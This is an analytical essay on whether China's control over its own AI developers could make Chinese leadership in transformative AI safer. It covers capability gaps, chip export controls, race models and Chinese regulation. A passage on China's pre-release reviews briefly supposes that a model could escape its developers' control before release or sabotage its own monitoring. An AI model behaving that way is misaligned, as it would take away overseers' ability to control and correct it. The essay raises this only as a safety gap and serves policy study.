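# Coordination at home against the risks of foreign leadership in transformative AI

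## What is being weighed against what?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and many writers on AI policy ask which country should get there first. Most Western writers prefer the United States because of their political values. A smaller group starts from safety. They worry that developers will race, each giving up some safety to avoid falling behind, and that the race could end in AI takeover, the loss of human control to AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended. A government with firm control over its own developers, which this group usually takes to be China's, could forbid such shortcuts. It might then be safer for that country to be ahead, even if one dislikes its politics.

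The original argument is SoerenMind's *Favoring China in the AI race*, a three-paragraph post on the discussion forum LessWrong. It dates from 2020 or later, since SoerenMind counts the control of COVID among China's successes. The reasoning has four steps.

1. In a many-polar world, one in which many states and firms hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest, a crucial problem is coordinating companies: monitoring them and making sure that they don't cut corners.
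2. China is in many ways better than Western countries at solving such problems within its borders, because the state has authority over companies and tends to own them, directly or through a chain of funds.
3. Chinese leadership in AI has disadvantages, but they seem smaller in a many-polar world, where many actors besides the Chinese government share ownership of the future.
4. So in a many-polar world it may be right to favour China in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work that people do.

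SoerenMind puts the last step as a question, and grants that the disadvantages may outweigh the gain. The post contains no estimate of either.

The argument depends heavily on the words "many-polar" in its third premise. The worst political outcomes that people fear from AI come through a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so large that its holder could impose its will on all others, or through lock-in, in which AI makes a political order or set of values so stable that nobody can change it. In a many-polar world nobody has a decisive strategic advantage, by definition, and it is hard to picture one government locking in its order everywhere. The third premise therefore leaves the gravest risks out of the comparison. The serious risks that remain include a government's repression of its own people, the use of AI by the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), and pressure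 on other countries. If one country does pull far ahead, the argument weakens in two ways. The character of the dominant government matters far more, and coordination among many firms matters less because one project has left the others behind. It is unclear which of these worlds is coming.

The second premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion. Internal coordination is a country's capacity to make its own AI developers keep common safety rules, share information and slow down together, but it doesn't cover developers in other countries. If Chinese companies led, Beijing could restrain them, and their systems would presumably be the most dangerous, but American companies would still be racing behind them. How hard the two sides race depends partly on what theorists call enmity (how much worse a competitor finds a rival's safe victory than its own), and a government that dreads a foreign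 victory may not want to restrain its own developers.

The post's second claim is about alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. SoerenMind concedes that China does less of it than the West, but suggests that China could expand it faster at a critical moment because its government is bigger, has more say over what companies and people work on, and has a better record with very large projects. This claim doesn't depend on a many-polar world. It does require researchers and computing power that China could redirect, and the evidence for these is weaker. DeepSeek, perhaps the best-known Chinese developer, had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, adds that a shortage of computing power leaves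 researchers in Chinese companies less free to try new ideas. A state can order engineers to change subject within weeks, but that wouldn't give them more chips.

The main developers that would be coordinated are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also called Zhipu (GLM), Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance in China. Alibaba, Tencent, Z.ai and MiniMax are publicly traded, which fits poorly with the picture of state-owned firms. The second premise could still be true, since a government can control a company it doesn't own. Ownership is therefore poor evidence either way, and the premise has to be judged by what the Chinese government has made these companies do.

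Which countries count as "foreign" depends on where the reader lives. Roughly four in five people live in neither China nor the United States, so leadership by either country would be foreign to them. Someone in Jakarta or São Paulo who asks which leader would be safer has no reason to treat an American lead as the neutral starting point.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The leader is the country whose developers have the most capable AI systems, and its lead is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival, measured in months or in capability. The United States is the leader at the end of 2026. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index, and in its data to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap was always between four and 14 months.

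A shorter figure, four months, has circulated since the spring of 2026. It comes from Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or change them, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. From January 2026 the best open-weight models lagged by that much on average, or by 8 points on the index, about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5. People quote this as the gap between the countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese. That was roughly accurate in the spring of 2026, when Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, above the 149.1 of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. It will be misleading if Chinese companies start to keep their best models closed.

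Measuring the lag in months is also less precise than it sounds, because companies release models in jumps. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, the slightly stronger Gemini 3 Pro from Google, which scored 153.5, was five months old, so counting from its release makes the lag too short. Counting from GPT-5, which was slightly weaker at 150.0 and eight months old, makes it too long. The blogger scaling01 explains this problem in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and would rather fit a smooth line to each side's scores and measure the lag between the lines. The scores themselves would still be uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the upper end is almost the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model that month.

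A bigger source of disagreement is who runs the tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 model was about two months behind the American frontier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, used some private tests and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. Z.ai likewise placed its GLM-5.2, from June 2026, between two versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic had released that spring, while CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from the previous December. Developers can train towards public tests, so the lower scores on private ones are believable. But CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing countries, and outsiders can't check its private tests.

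The size of America's lead also depends on which skill is measured. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building what a user sees on a web page) in tests run by the evaluator Arena. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, found that the same model fell significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. Epoch's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry, compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on cyber skills alone. Hacking ability is surely a better indicator of the balance of power than front-end coding.

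A gap in benchmark points can be a worse guide to how far Chinese models trail than a gap in months. In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the Chinese deficit at a record low of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, based on scores of 81.1 against 83.4 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). When the best models score close together near the top of a test, a small difference can hide many months of work. Something similar seems to have happened on the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by the software nonprofit Mozilla, which calculated that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on data to 1 September. By late November the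 best Chinese model was 18 points behind, at 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In between, American companies had released stronger models and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, and the two gaps alone don't show how much each change contributed.

President Trump has given a larger estimate of the American lead. "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," he told reporters in September 2026, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He cited no measurement, and he was explaining why he would not open American AI to China. Lags that long have occurred since 2023, but only at the far end of Epoch's range. The gaps measured in 2026 are mostly between four and nine months, and that is the range to work with. It covers only models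 that outsiders can test, and unreleased models from companies on either side could make the actual gap larger or smaller.

### What governments can change

No authority chooses which country leads in AI, so "favouring" China can only mean doing things that shorten the American lead or declining to do things that lengthen it. The strongest instrument is the export control on chips. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, and the best come from Nvidia, an American company whose foreign sales the US government can subject to licensing. Qian regards advanced chips and memory as China's binding constraint, one that its plentiful electricity cannot offset. The hardware gap is large. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT chip offers 2 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations a second) at its fastest setting, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 offers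 50 for running finished models.

Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad or buying smuggled ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent. On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted both routes. It now requires licences for the most advanced chips in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, to reduce diversion to China, according to bdnews24.com's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Data centres anywhere in the world must also obtain a licence before selling large amounts of advanced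 computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). For the five countries named, foreign leadership in AI already means that Washington decides which chips their data centres may buy.

The summit did not change the rule. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Trump said that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and could accept a complete stop, though he added that China would then make its own, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that he had also suggested that week that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or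 three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The policy of late 2026 may not last, because Trump's cabinet is divided between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling American chips to China, and Bessent, who is more hawkish.

It is hard to say how much the rule will lengthen the American lead. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips, but much will depend on enforcement and on China's response. The Business Times explained that Washington had been holding back new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady flow of Chinese critical minerals, a tacit bargain that the rule now strains. The day after the announcement, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell by more than 6 per cent, while those of the Chinese chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9 per cent. Investors were betting that the curbs would speed up the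 growth of China's own chip industry, which Beijing has also encouraged by steering companies away from some chips that Washington was willing to sell. Controls that slow Chinese developers in 2027 could leave them less dependent on American hardware some years later.

Companies mostly control a second instrument, defence against distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). Many people in the industry believe that Chinese developers owe part of their progress to distillation, though several of those developers deny it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026.

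The usual case for both measures is about safety. In an essay that Qian quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would overtake them. On the figures above, this would allow a pause of four to nine months at most, and a longer lead would allow a longer pause. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, got no clear answer, and concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down at all. Trump's remarks to reporters in September support this concern. He said he believed the country was at least a year ahead, but he ruled out "putting on brakes".

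A lead makes it possible to slow down but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Someone persuaded by SoerenMind would want to loosen the November rule, and someone persuaded by Amodei would want to tighten it. Both want the front-runner to have room for caution, but they disagree about which government would use that room.

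## How much risk does coordination among developers remove?

A front-runner has room for caution only while its rivals can't use that caution to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a mathematical model simple enough to work through by hand, which later researchers have extended in several directions. With one extension, the model shows when control over a country's own developers would reduce the danger and when it would make no difference.

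### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

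Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. Because capability and safety share a scale, the leader can be safer than its rival by up to Δ and still finish first. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by going just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If the rival stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

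s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader has no reason to be less safe than this limit, since that would only increase its own chance of disaster. If it were safer, it would lose the race. So it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the top team. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Overtaking and staying behind are then both worth 0.2 to the rival. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the rival would get almost 0.3 by overtaking and 0.25 by staying behind, so it would overtake and the chance of disaster would rise to 70 per cent.

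The enmity in this calculation is how much the follower would hate to lose. The leader's own enmity doesn't affect the result, because the follower's temptation to gamble is what limits the leader.

### Rivals at home and abroad

The paper assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other team, and mentions unequal enmities only as a possible refinement. Studying domestic coordination requires that refinement, because an American company presumably minds losing to another American company less than losing to a Chinese one. The analysis that follows therefore extends the paper's model and is not a result from the paper.

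Each rival makes the calculation above with its own distance from the leader and its own enmity, so the leader's safety can't exceed the smallest resulting ratio. Suppose an American company leads, an American rival with an enmity of 0.25 is 0.1 behind, and a Chinese rival with an enmity of 0.8 is 0.4 behind.

| Rival | Leader's lead | Rival's enmity | Highest safety the leader can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
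| American | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Chinese | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Competition from the American rival limits the leader to a safety level of 0.4. If the two American teams merge, only the Chinese rival remains, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. The merger lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 50 per cent, which is worthwhile but far from a solution.

These numbers are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the American rival were only 0.02 behind, the leader's level of safety could be no higher than 0.08, and a merger would cut the chance of disaster from 92 to 50 per cent. If instead the Chinese rival were 0.2 behind, it alone would limit the leader's safety to 0.25, and merging the American teams would not reduce the risk. Internal coordination removes only domestic pressure, so foreign pressure limits how much it can reduce the risk.

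Changing the leader is more dangerous than either steady state. As China catches up in the original example, safety stays at 0.4 until the American lead falls to 0.32, because the American rival is still the tighter limit. After that the Chinese rival is the tighter limit, and safety falls to 0.125 at a lead of 0.1 and to zero, meaning no precautions at all, when the two countries are level. If China then pulls ahead, safety rises again from zero. Even if China controlled its own developers perfectly, it would need a lead of more than 0.32 before its AI was safer than the American one would have been at the start, assuming that the Americans' enmity is also 0.8.

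This is a serious problem for anyone who would favour China on safety grounds, but a change of leader is dangerous only if somebody finishes transformative AI while it is under way. A change some years earlier could be harmless, while one in the last year could be the worst outcome of all.

Nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units. If dropping every precaution would save a developer 20 months, a lead of four to nine months would be 0.2 to 0.45. Against a rival with enmity of 0.8, that lead would allow safety of 0.25 to 0.56. The 20 months is a guess, and with a larger figure the same lead would be smaller in the model's units and allow less safety.

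### More teams and more information

The paper also covers races in which teams know less about one another. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. The table shows the chance of disaster in races with enmity of 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
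|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually increase the risk. When all teams know each other's capability, the danger comes from a close second, and the gap between first and second is likely to be smaller with more teams. In the middle row, however, five teams are safer than two at μ = 5. There, each team knows only its own capability and gambles if it is weak, but with five teams a weak one is less likely to win. In that case, merging developers could slightly increase the risk.

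Ignorance is never worse than knowledge in this model, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as their most surprising result. The real race is between the table's two lower rows, since anyone can test a released AI model but outsiders know little about unreleased ones.

The result about information depends on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by adding luck. They call a race decisive when a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely. As decisiveness grows without limit, their formula becomes min(1, Δ/e) again, which is a useful check on the derivation above. In less decisive races both sides are safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning, and public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private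 knowledge. Their historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, each side invests less in safety, since it bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This makes the American companies racing behind a Chinese leader a bigger problem for SoerenMind's proposal. In the two-team limit, the follower chooses a safety level (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity, so if enmity is 0.8 and the leader chooses 0.5, its rival chooses 0.1.

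### Does a large lead make developers safer?

In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic argues for a large American lead. If Chinese developers are level or close behind, the company says, firms in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It wants the United States to tighten chip controls and stop distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

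Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He isn't convinced that a large American lead would necessarily make outcomes safer, and he cites *Racing to the Precipice* for the finding that extra teams can reduce risk when capability is high. That finding, the exception in the table's middle row, concerns the number of teams when each knows only its own capability, not the size of the lead. The paper's formula for the lead supports Anthropic, since a longer lead allows more safety, up to the point where the leader can take every precaution without losing its lead.

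*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, gives Ding's doubt better support. It models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, so a large gap is safer, as Anthropic would expect. When the states are very hostile, the result reverses, and Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as finding more risk with a larger gap. A bitter rival that is behind but still has a chance may gamble on an unsafe system, whereas if it were level it could hope to win without gambling.

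In Armstrong's model this can't happen, because the leader anticipates the gamble and cuts safety just enough to make it pointless. Real leaders may not react so precisely. Relations between the United States and China could fit either case, so both the sign and the size of the effect are uncertain.

The policies that lengthen a lead may also raise the rival's enmity. If chip controls increased the American lead from 0.4 to 0.48 and Chinese enmity from 0.8 to 0.96, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if checks built into chips turn out to be useful for enforcing agreements, though he grants that the controls may still be worth it. Whether a big lead helps negotiations is also unclear in theory. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader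 shares other discoveries in return. When technological supremacy is very valuable, the size of the gap determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they are ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In every round each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but increased their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, players were not more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

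The title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran afterwards. Players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead, but this effect was borderline, with a p-value of 0.048 in one of the two fullest regressions and 0.113 in the other. There was stronger evidence that players became more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. On balance, the experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's risky choices than that being ahead makes them careful. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI takeover would hurt everyone.

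A longer lead probably helps if the rival is weak or not very hostile, but it may not help against a capable and frightened rival. Anthropic is too confident in treating the benefit as a general rule.

### Can fear of disaster replace a government?

Government coordination is worth less if developers would restrain themselves anyway. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do so. In their model, each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to top speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap.

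If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace because each knows that racing endangers its own future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A government could do a lot of good with little intervention in that middle range, because it would only have to convince each firm that the other will hold back.

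The model gives a rough idea of how high the risk must be for firms to keep pace with safety research rather than race. Suppose both firms' profits would grow ten percentage points a year faster if they raced than if they kept pace. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, pacing is better for both firms only once that risk reaches about 10 per cent a year. Below that level, their pacing strategy cannot work. Someone who thinks the danger is real but well below 10 per cent a year should expect such firms to race unless somebody stops them. The threshold would be lower if firms cared about the harm to everyone else, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out.

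They also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can learn only how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can use what they know about each other to reward restraint. Repeated choices seem closer to AI development, where companies release models every few months, so transparency is probably good for safety despite the table above.

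Other recent models differ on whether shared danger is enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two evenly matched countries in which a catastrophe would strike both. The danger doesn't deter them, because a country that held back would still suffer a catastrophe its rival caused. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. In its model, the loser of a safe race receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W has the same role as enmity in Armstrong's model. A moratorium is easier to reach when a country would lose less by coming second.

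*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into labs' tendency to discount the future, the danger that one lab's haste creates for others, and the contest for first place. A government with authority over all of a country's labs would have reason to consider the danger to each of them and ignore the contest between them, but it could still discount the future as heavily as they did.

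### Would one national project be safer?

The most complete form of coordination is to merge a country's developers, or those of all Western countries, into a single project. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes the strongest safety argument for such a merger. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, each spends a larger part of its share on speed, and the risk rises. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a disaster would also hit any firm that dropped out.

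It would then be safer to have fewer firms, each with more resources. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress (UChicago Harris, 2026). A merger could also lengthen the lead over foreign rivals by combining several companies' chips. If it raised the lead in the earlier example from 0.4 to 0.5, the merged team could maintain a safety level of 0.625.

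This argument is weakest on how a foreign government would react. Beijing might see an American national project as a bid for a decisive strategic advantage and become more desperate to stop it. If Chinese enmity rose from 0.8 to 1, the merged team could manage only 0.4, the same as before the merger. Washington would presumably react in the same way to a Chinese project, so the objection also applies to SoerenMind's reasoning. One project has fewer points of entry to guard than several, which matters because a stolen model can erase a lead, but foreign spies would also try harder to get in.

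A single project would also concentrate power. With several companies at the frontier, none of them can use its AI against the government or the public without worrying about the others, and if a government abuses one company's AI, another company may refuse to help. A merged project would lack these checks, so whoever controls it could attempt lock-in at home before any foreign country was in a position to object. The race models omit this risk, which is the main drawback of a merger, because they count only accidents. Their results will therefore tend to favor merging.

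A common rule could achieve the same safety without the merger. In the earlier example, suppose the government requires both American companies to maintain safety of at least 0.5. The American rival can no longer go below that level, so the leader can maintain 0.5, as it could after a merger. The rule requires inspectors who can tell whether companies are complying, and a merger might be easier to supervise. But where inspection works, the accident models alone give little reason to prefer a single project. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances by entering the race alongside private ones, which would leave more than one project.

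### When domestic rules cost a country its lead

A rule that slows a country's own developers may let foreign ones overtake them. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists factors that determine the size of this problem. Stein-Perlman wrote the list quickly and for the United States, but the same factors apply to any leading country.

How much a rule slows American developers depends partly on what it requires. Requirements to report incidents or clarify who is liable for harm hardly slow anyone, whereas strong limits on large training runs do. A rule that the leading developers already follow doesn't slow them, but it also adds little safety. Limits on publishing research or model parameters might even lengthen the American lead, since foreign developers learn from both. A rule's effect on the lead also depends on whether foreign companies would follow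 it voluntarily (Stein-Perlman thinks this very unlikely), whether the United States could impose it beyond its borders, and whether an American company could avoid it by moving to another country.

The damage from a shrinking lead depends on how far behind the rival is, how much computing power it can get, whether its developers are less careful, and how much worse it would be for its government to control powerful AI. The leading country may also panic and repeal the rule once it sees its lead shrinking. Slowing down now uses up time that might do more good later, when systems are more dangerous and regulators know more about what to require.

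Stein-Perlman guessed in 2023 that the United States should avoid slowing its leading labs much and should focus on safety measures that don't slow those labs down and on slowing foreign progress. He would change his mind if foreign labs turned out to be further behind than he believed, or if American labs turned out to be less safe, relative to foreign ones, than he believed.

In the extended model, if the Chinese rival is 0.4 behind and its enmity is 0.8, Washington can require safety of up to 0.5 without losing the lead. If Washington requires 0.7, the rival overtakes with safety just below 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 70 per cent.

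But if Washington could impose a much stricter rule that credibly committed its companies to total safety, the Chinese rival could win with safety of almost 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 40 per cent. Deliberately losing the race would then be safer than winning it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that, among firms, a credible promise to go slowly can lead competitors to slow down too.

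This is the closest the race models come to supporting SoerenMind, and it depends on Chinese coordination. If two Chinese companies were 0.1 apart, with enmity of 0.25 towards each other, their own race would lower the winner's safety to 0.4 and eliminate the benefit. It also requires the American government to be willing to lose, which is hard to imagine, and the Chinese government to use the extra room for caution.

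## Can China coordinate its AI developers?

A race model represents a merger by removing one company from the calculation, but a government has only laws, inspectors and threats, and how well these work depends on the task. Officials can stop a product by ordering the company to withdraw it and checking that it has. Directing investment takes money and several years. The safety argument for Chinese leadership requires something harder, which is making rival laboratories share safety work or pause together even though each could gain by cheating. China has stopped many products and deals, but its record in directing investment is mixed, and there is no public case of it making competing AI laboratories pause.

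### Who owns the developers?

SoerenMind's claim about state ownership is mostly false for the leading AI developers. The table lists their main owners, based on company filings and press reports from 2021 to 2026. Stakes in private companies change with every funding round, so the older figures are only a rough guide.

| Developer | Main owners | State involvement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, with about 84 per cent in early 2025 | No known stake at that time |
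| Alibaba | Public shareholders; a partnership of senior managers nominates most of the board | 1 per cent of a media subsidiary |
| Tencent | Public shareholders, the largest being the Dutch investment company Prosus | No controlling stake |
| ByteDance | Foreign investors with about 60 per cent; the founder and staff have the rest | 1 per cent of its main Chinese subsidiary, with a board seat |
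| Moonshot AI | Founders and venture investors; Alibaba had about 36 per cent in 2024 | No controlling stake |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Public shareholders since January 2026; founders from Tsinghua University | Investment funds of several cities |
| MiniMax | Public shareholders since January 2026; its founder and Alibaba | No controlling stake |
| Xiaomi | Public shareholders; founder Lei Jun controls most of the votes | No controlling stake |

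The 1 per cent stakes are known as golden shares. A state fund buys one in a subsidiary and receives rights that such a small investor would not normally get, such as a seat on the board. At ByteDance's subsidiary, one of the three directors represents the state. Beijing designed golden shares for media and internet companies and uses them mainly to supervise content. They let officials see what a company is doing, but one director can't outvote the other two on how much computing power to use for a training run.

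Party committees are more widespread. The CCP's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, which includes every large technology company. The committee helps decide major business questions in state-owned firms, but in private firms its formal job is to see that the company follows the law and party policy, and management keeps the final say. Private managers probably listen to the committee anyway, because the same party controls the regulators and the courts. A committee could pass on an order to slow down and report whether the laboratory obeyed, though there is no public example of one intervening over AI safety.

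Zhipu comes closest to SoerenMind's picture. City funds from Beijing, Hangzhou, Chengdu and Zhuhai have invested in it, three of them within a few weeks in March 2025. But each city wants Zhipu's offices, jobs and tax payments for itself, and none gains from slower growth. This kind of state ownership could make a pause harder to arrange, because the cities compete with each other just as the developers do.

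### Permission to release a model

The state's most routine instrument is a security review before a model reaches the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a developer files its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with violations of "core socialist values". In a sample of the questions, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. By the end of 2024 the regulator had approved about 300 services.

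A company that builds on an already approved model faces a simpler process. It registers its application with the local regulator and displays the underlying model's name and filing number, according to *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Mercedes-Benz, for example, built its Chinese voice assistant on a ByteDance model.

This system gives Beijing a veto over public launches, but it covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers companies that sell only to businesses. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and let it write the code for its successor without filing anything. This is a large gap in protection against AI takeover, because a model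 could escape its developers' control before anyone decides to release it. The questions in the standard also mostly test what a model says, and a model that gives orthodox answers about history might still sabotage its own monitoring.

The CAC's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, reach further into product design. Before they took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents. One regulator's requirement was leading two fierce competitors to give up a feature at about the same time. This is the kind of common rule that the race models require, but it applies to companion chatbots rather than training runs.

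### From laxity to crackdown

Private ownership gave Chinese technology companies little protection from the government between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they suspended the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, which would have been the largest in history. In 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). The same year, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and the government banned tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects, which destroyed most of that industry.

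Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in her book *High Wire* (2024) why the crackdown was so sudden. China's top leaders can't follow every industry, so they leave supervision to agencies. While the leaders are praising an industry's growth, agencies have little reason to confront its biggest companies, and problems build up. Once a crisis gets the leaders' attention, each agency wants to show its zeal, several act at once, and an official who urges restraint risks looking disloyal. The campaign goes too far, investment and hiring suffer, and the leaders call for support for business. The agencies then relax again, roughly as they did in 2022 when the economy weakened.

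Zhang applied this account to AI in a 2024 article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. She argued that the early rules offered the public little protection and mainly signalled to companies that the state supported them. The Interim Measures fit her description because the April 2023 draft covered research and development, but the final text exempted it. She warned that such leniency could let accidents grow into disasters before regulators caught up.

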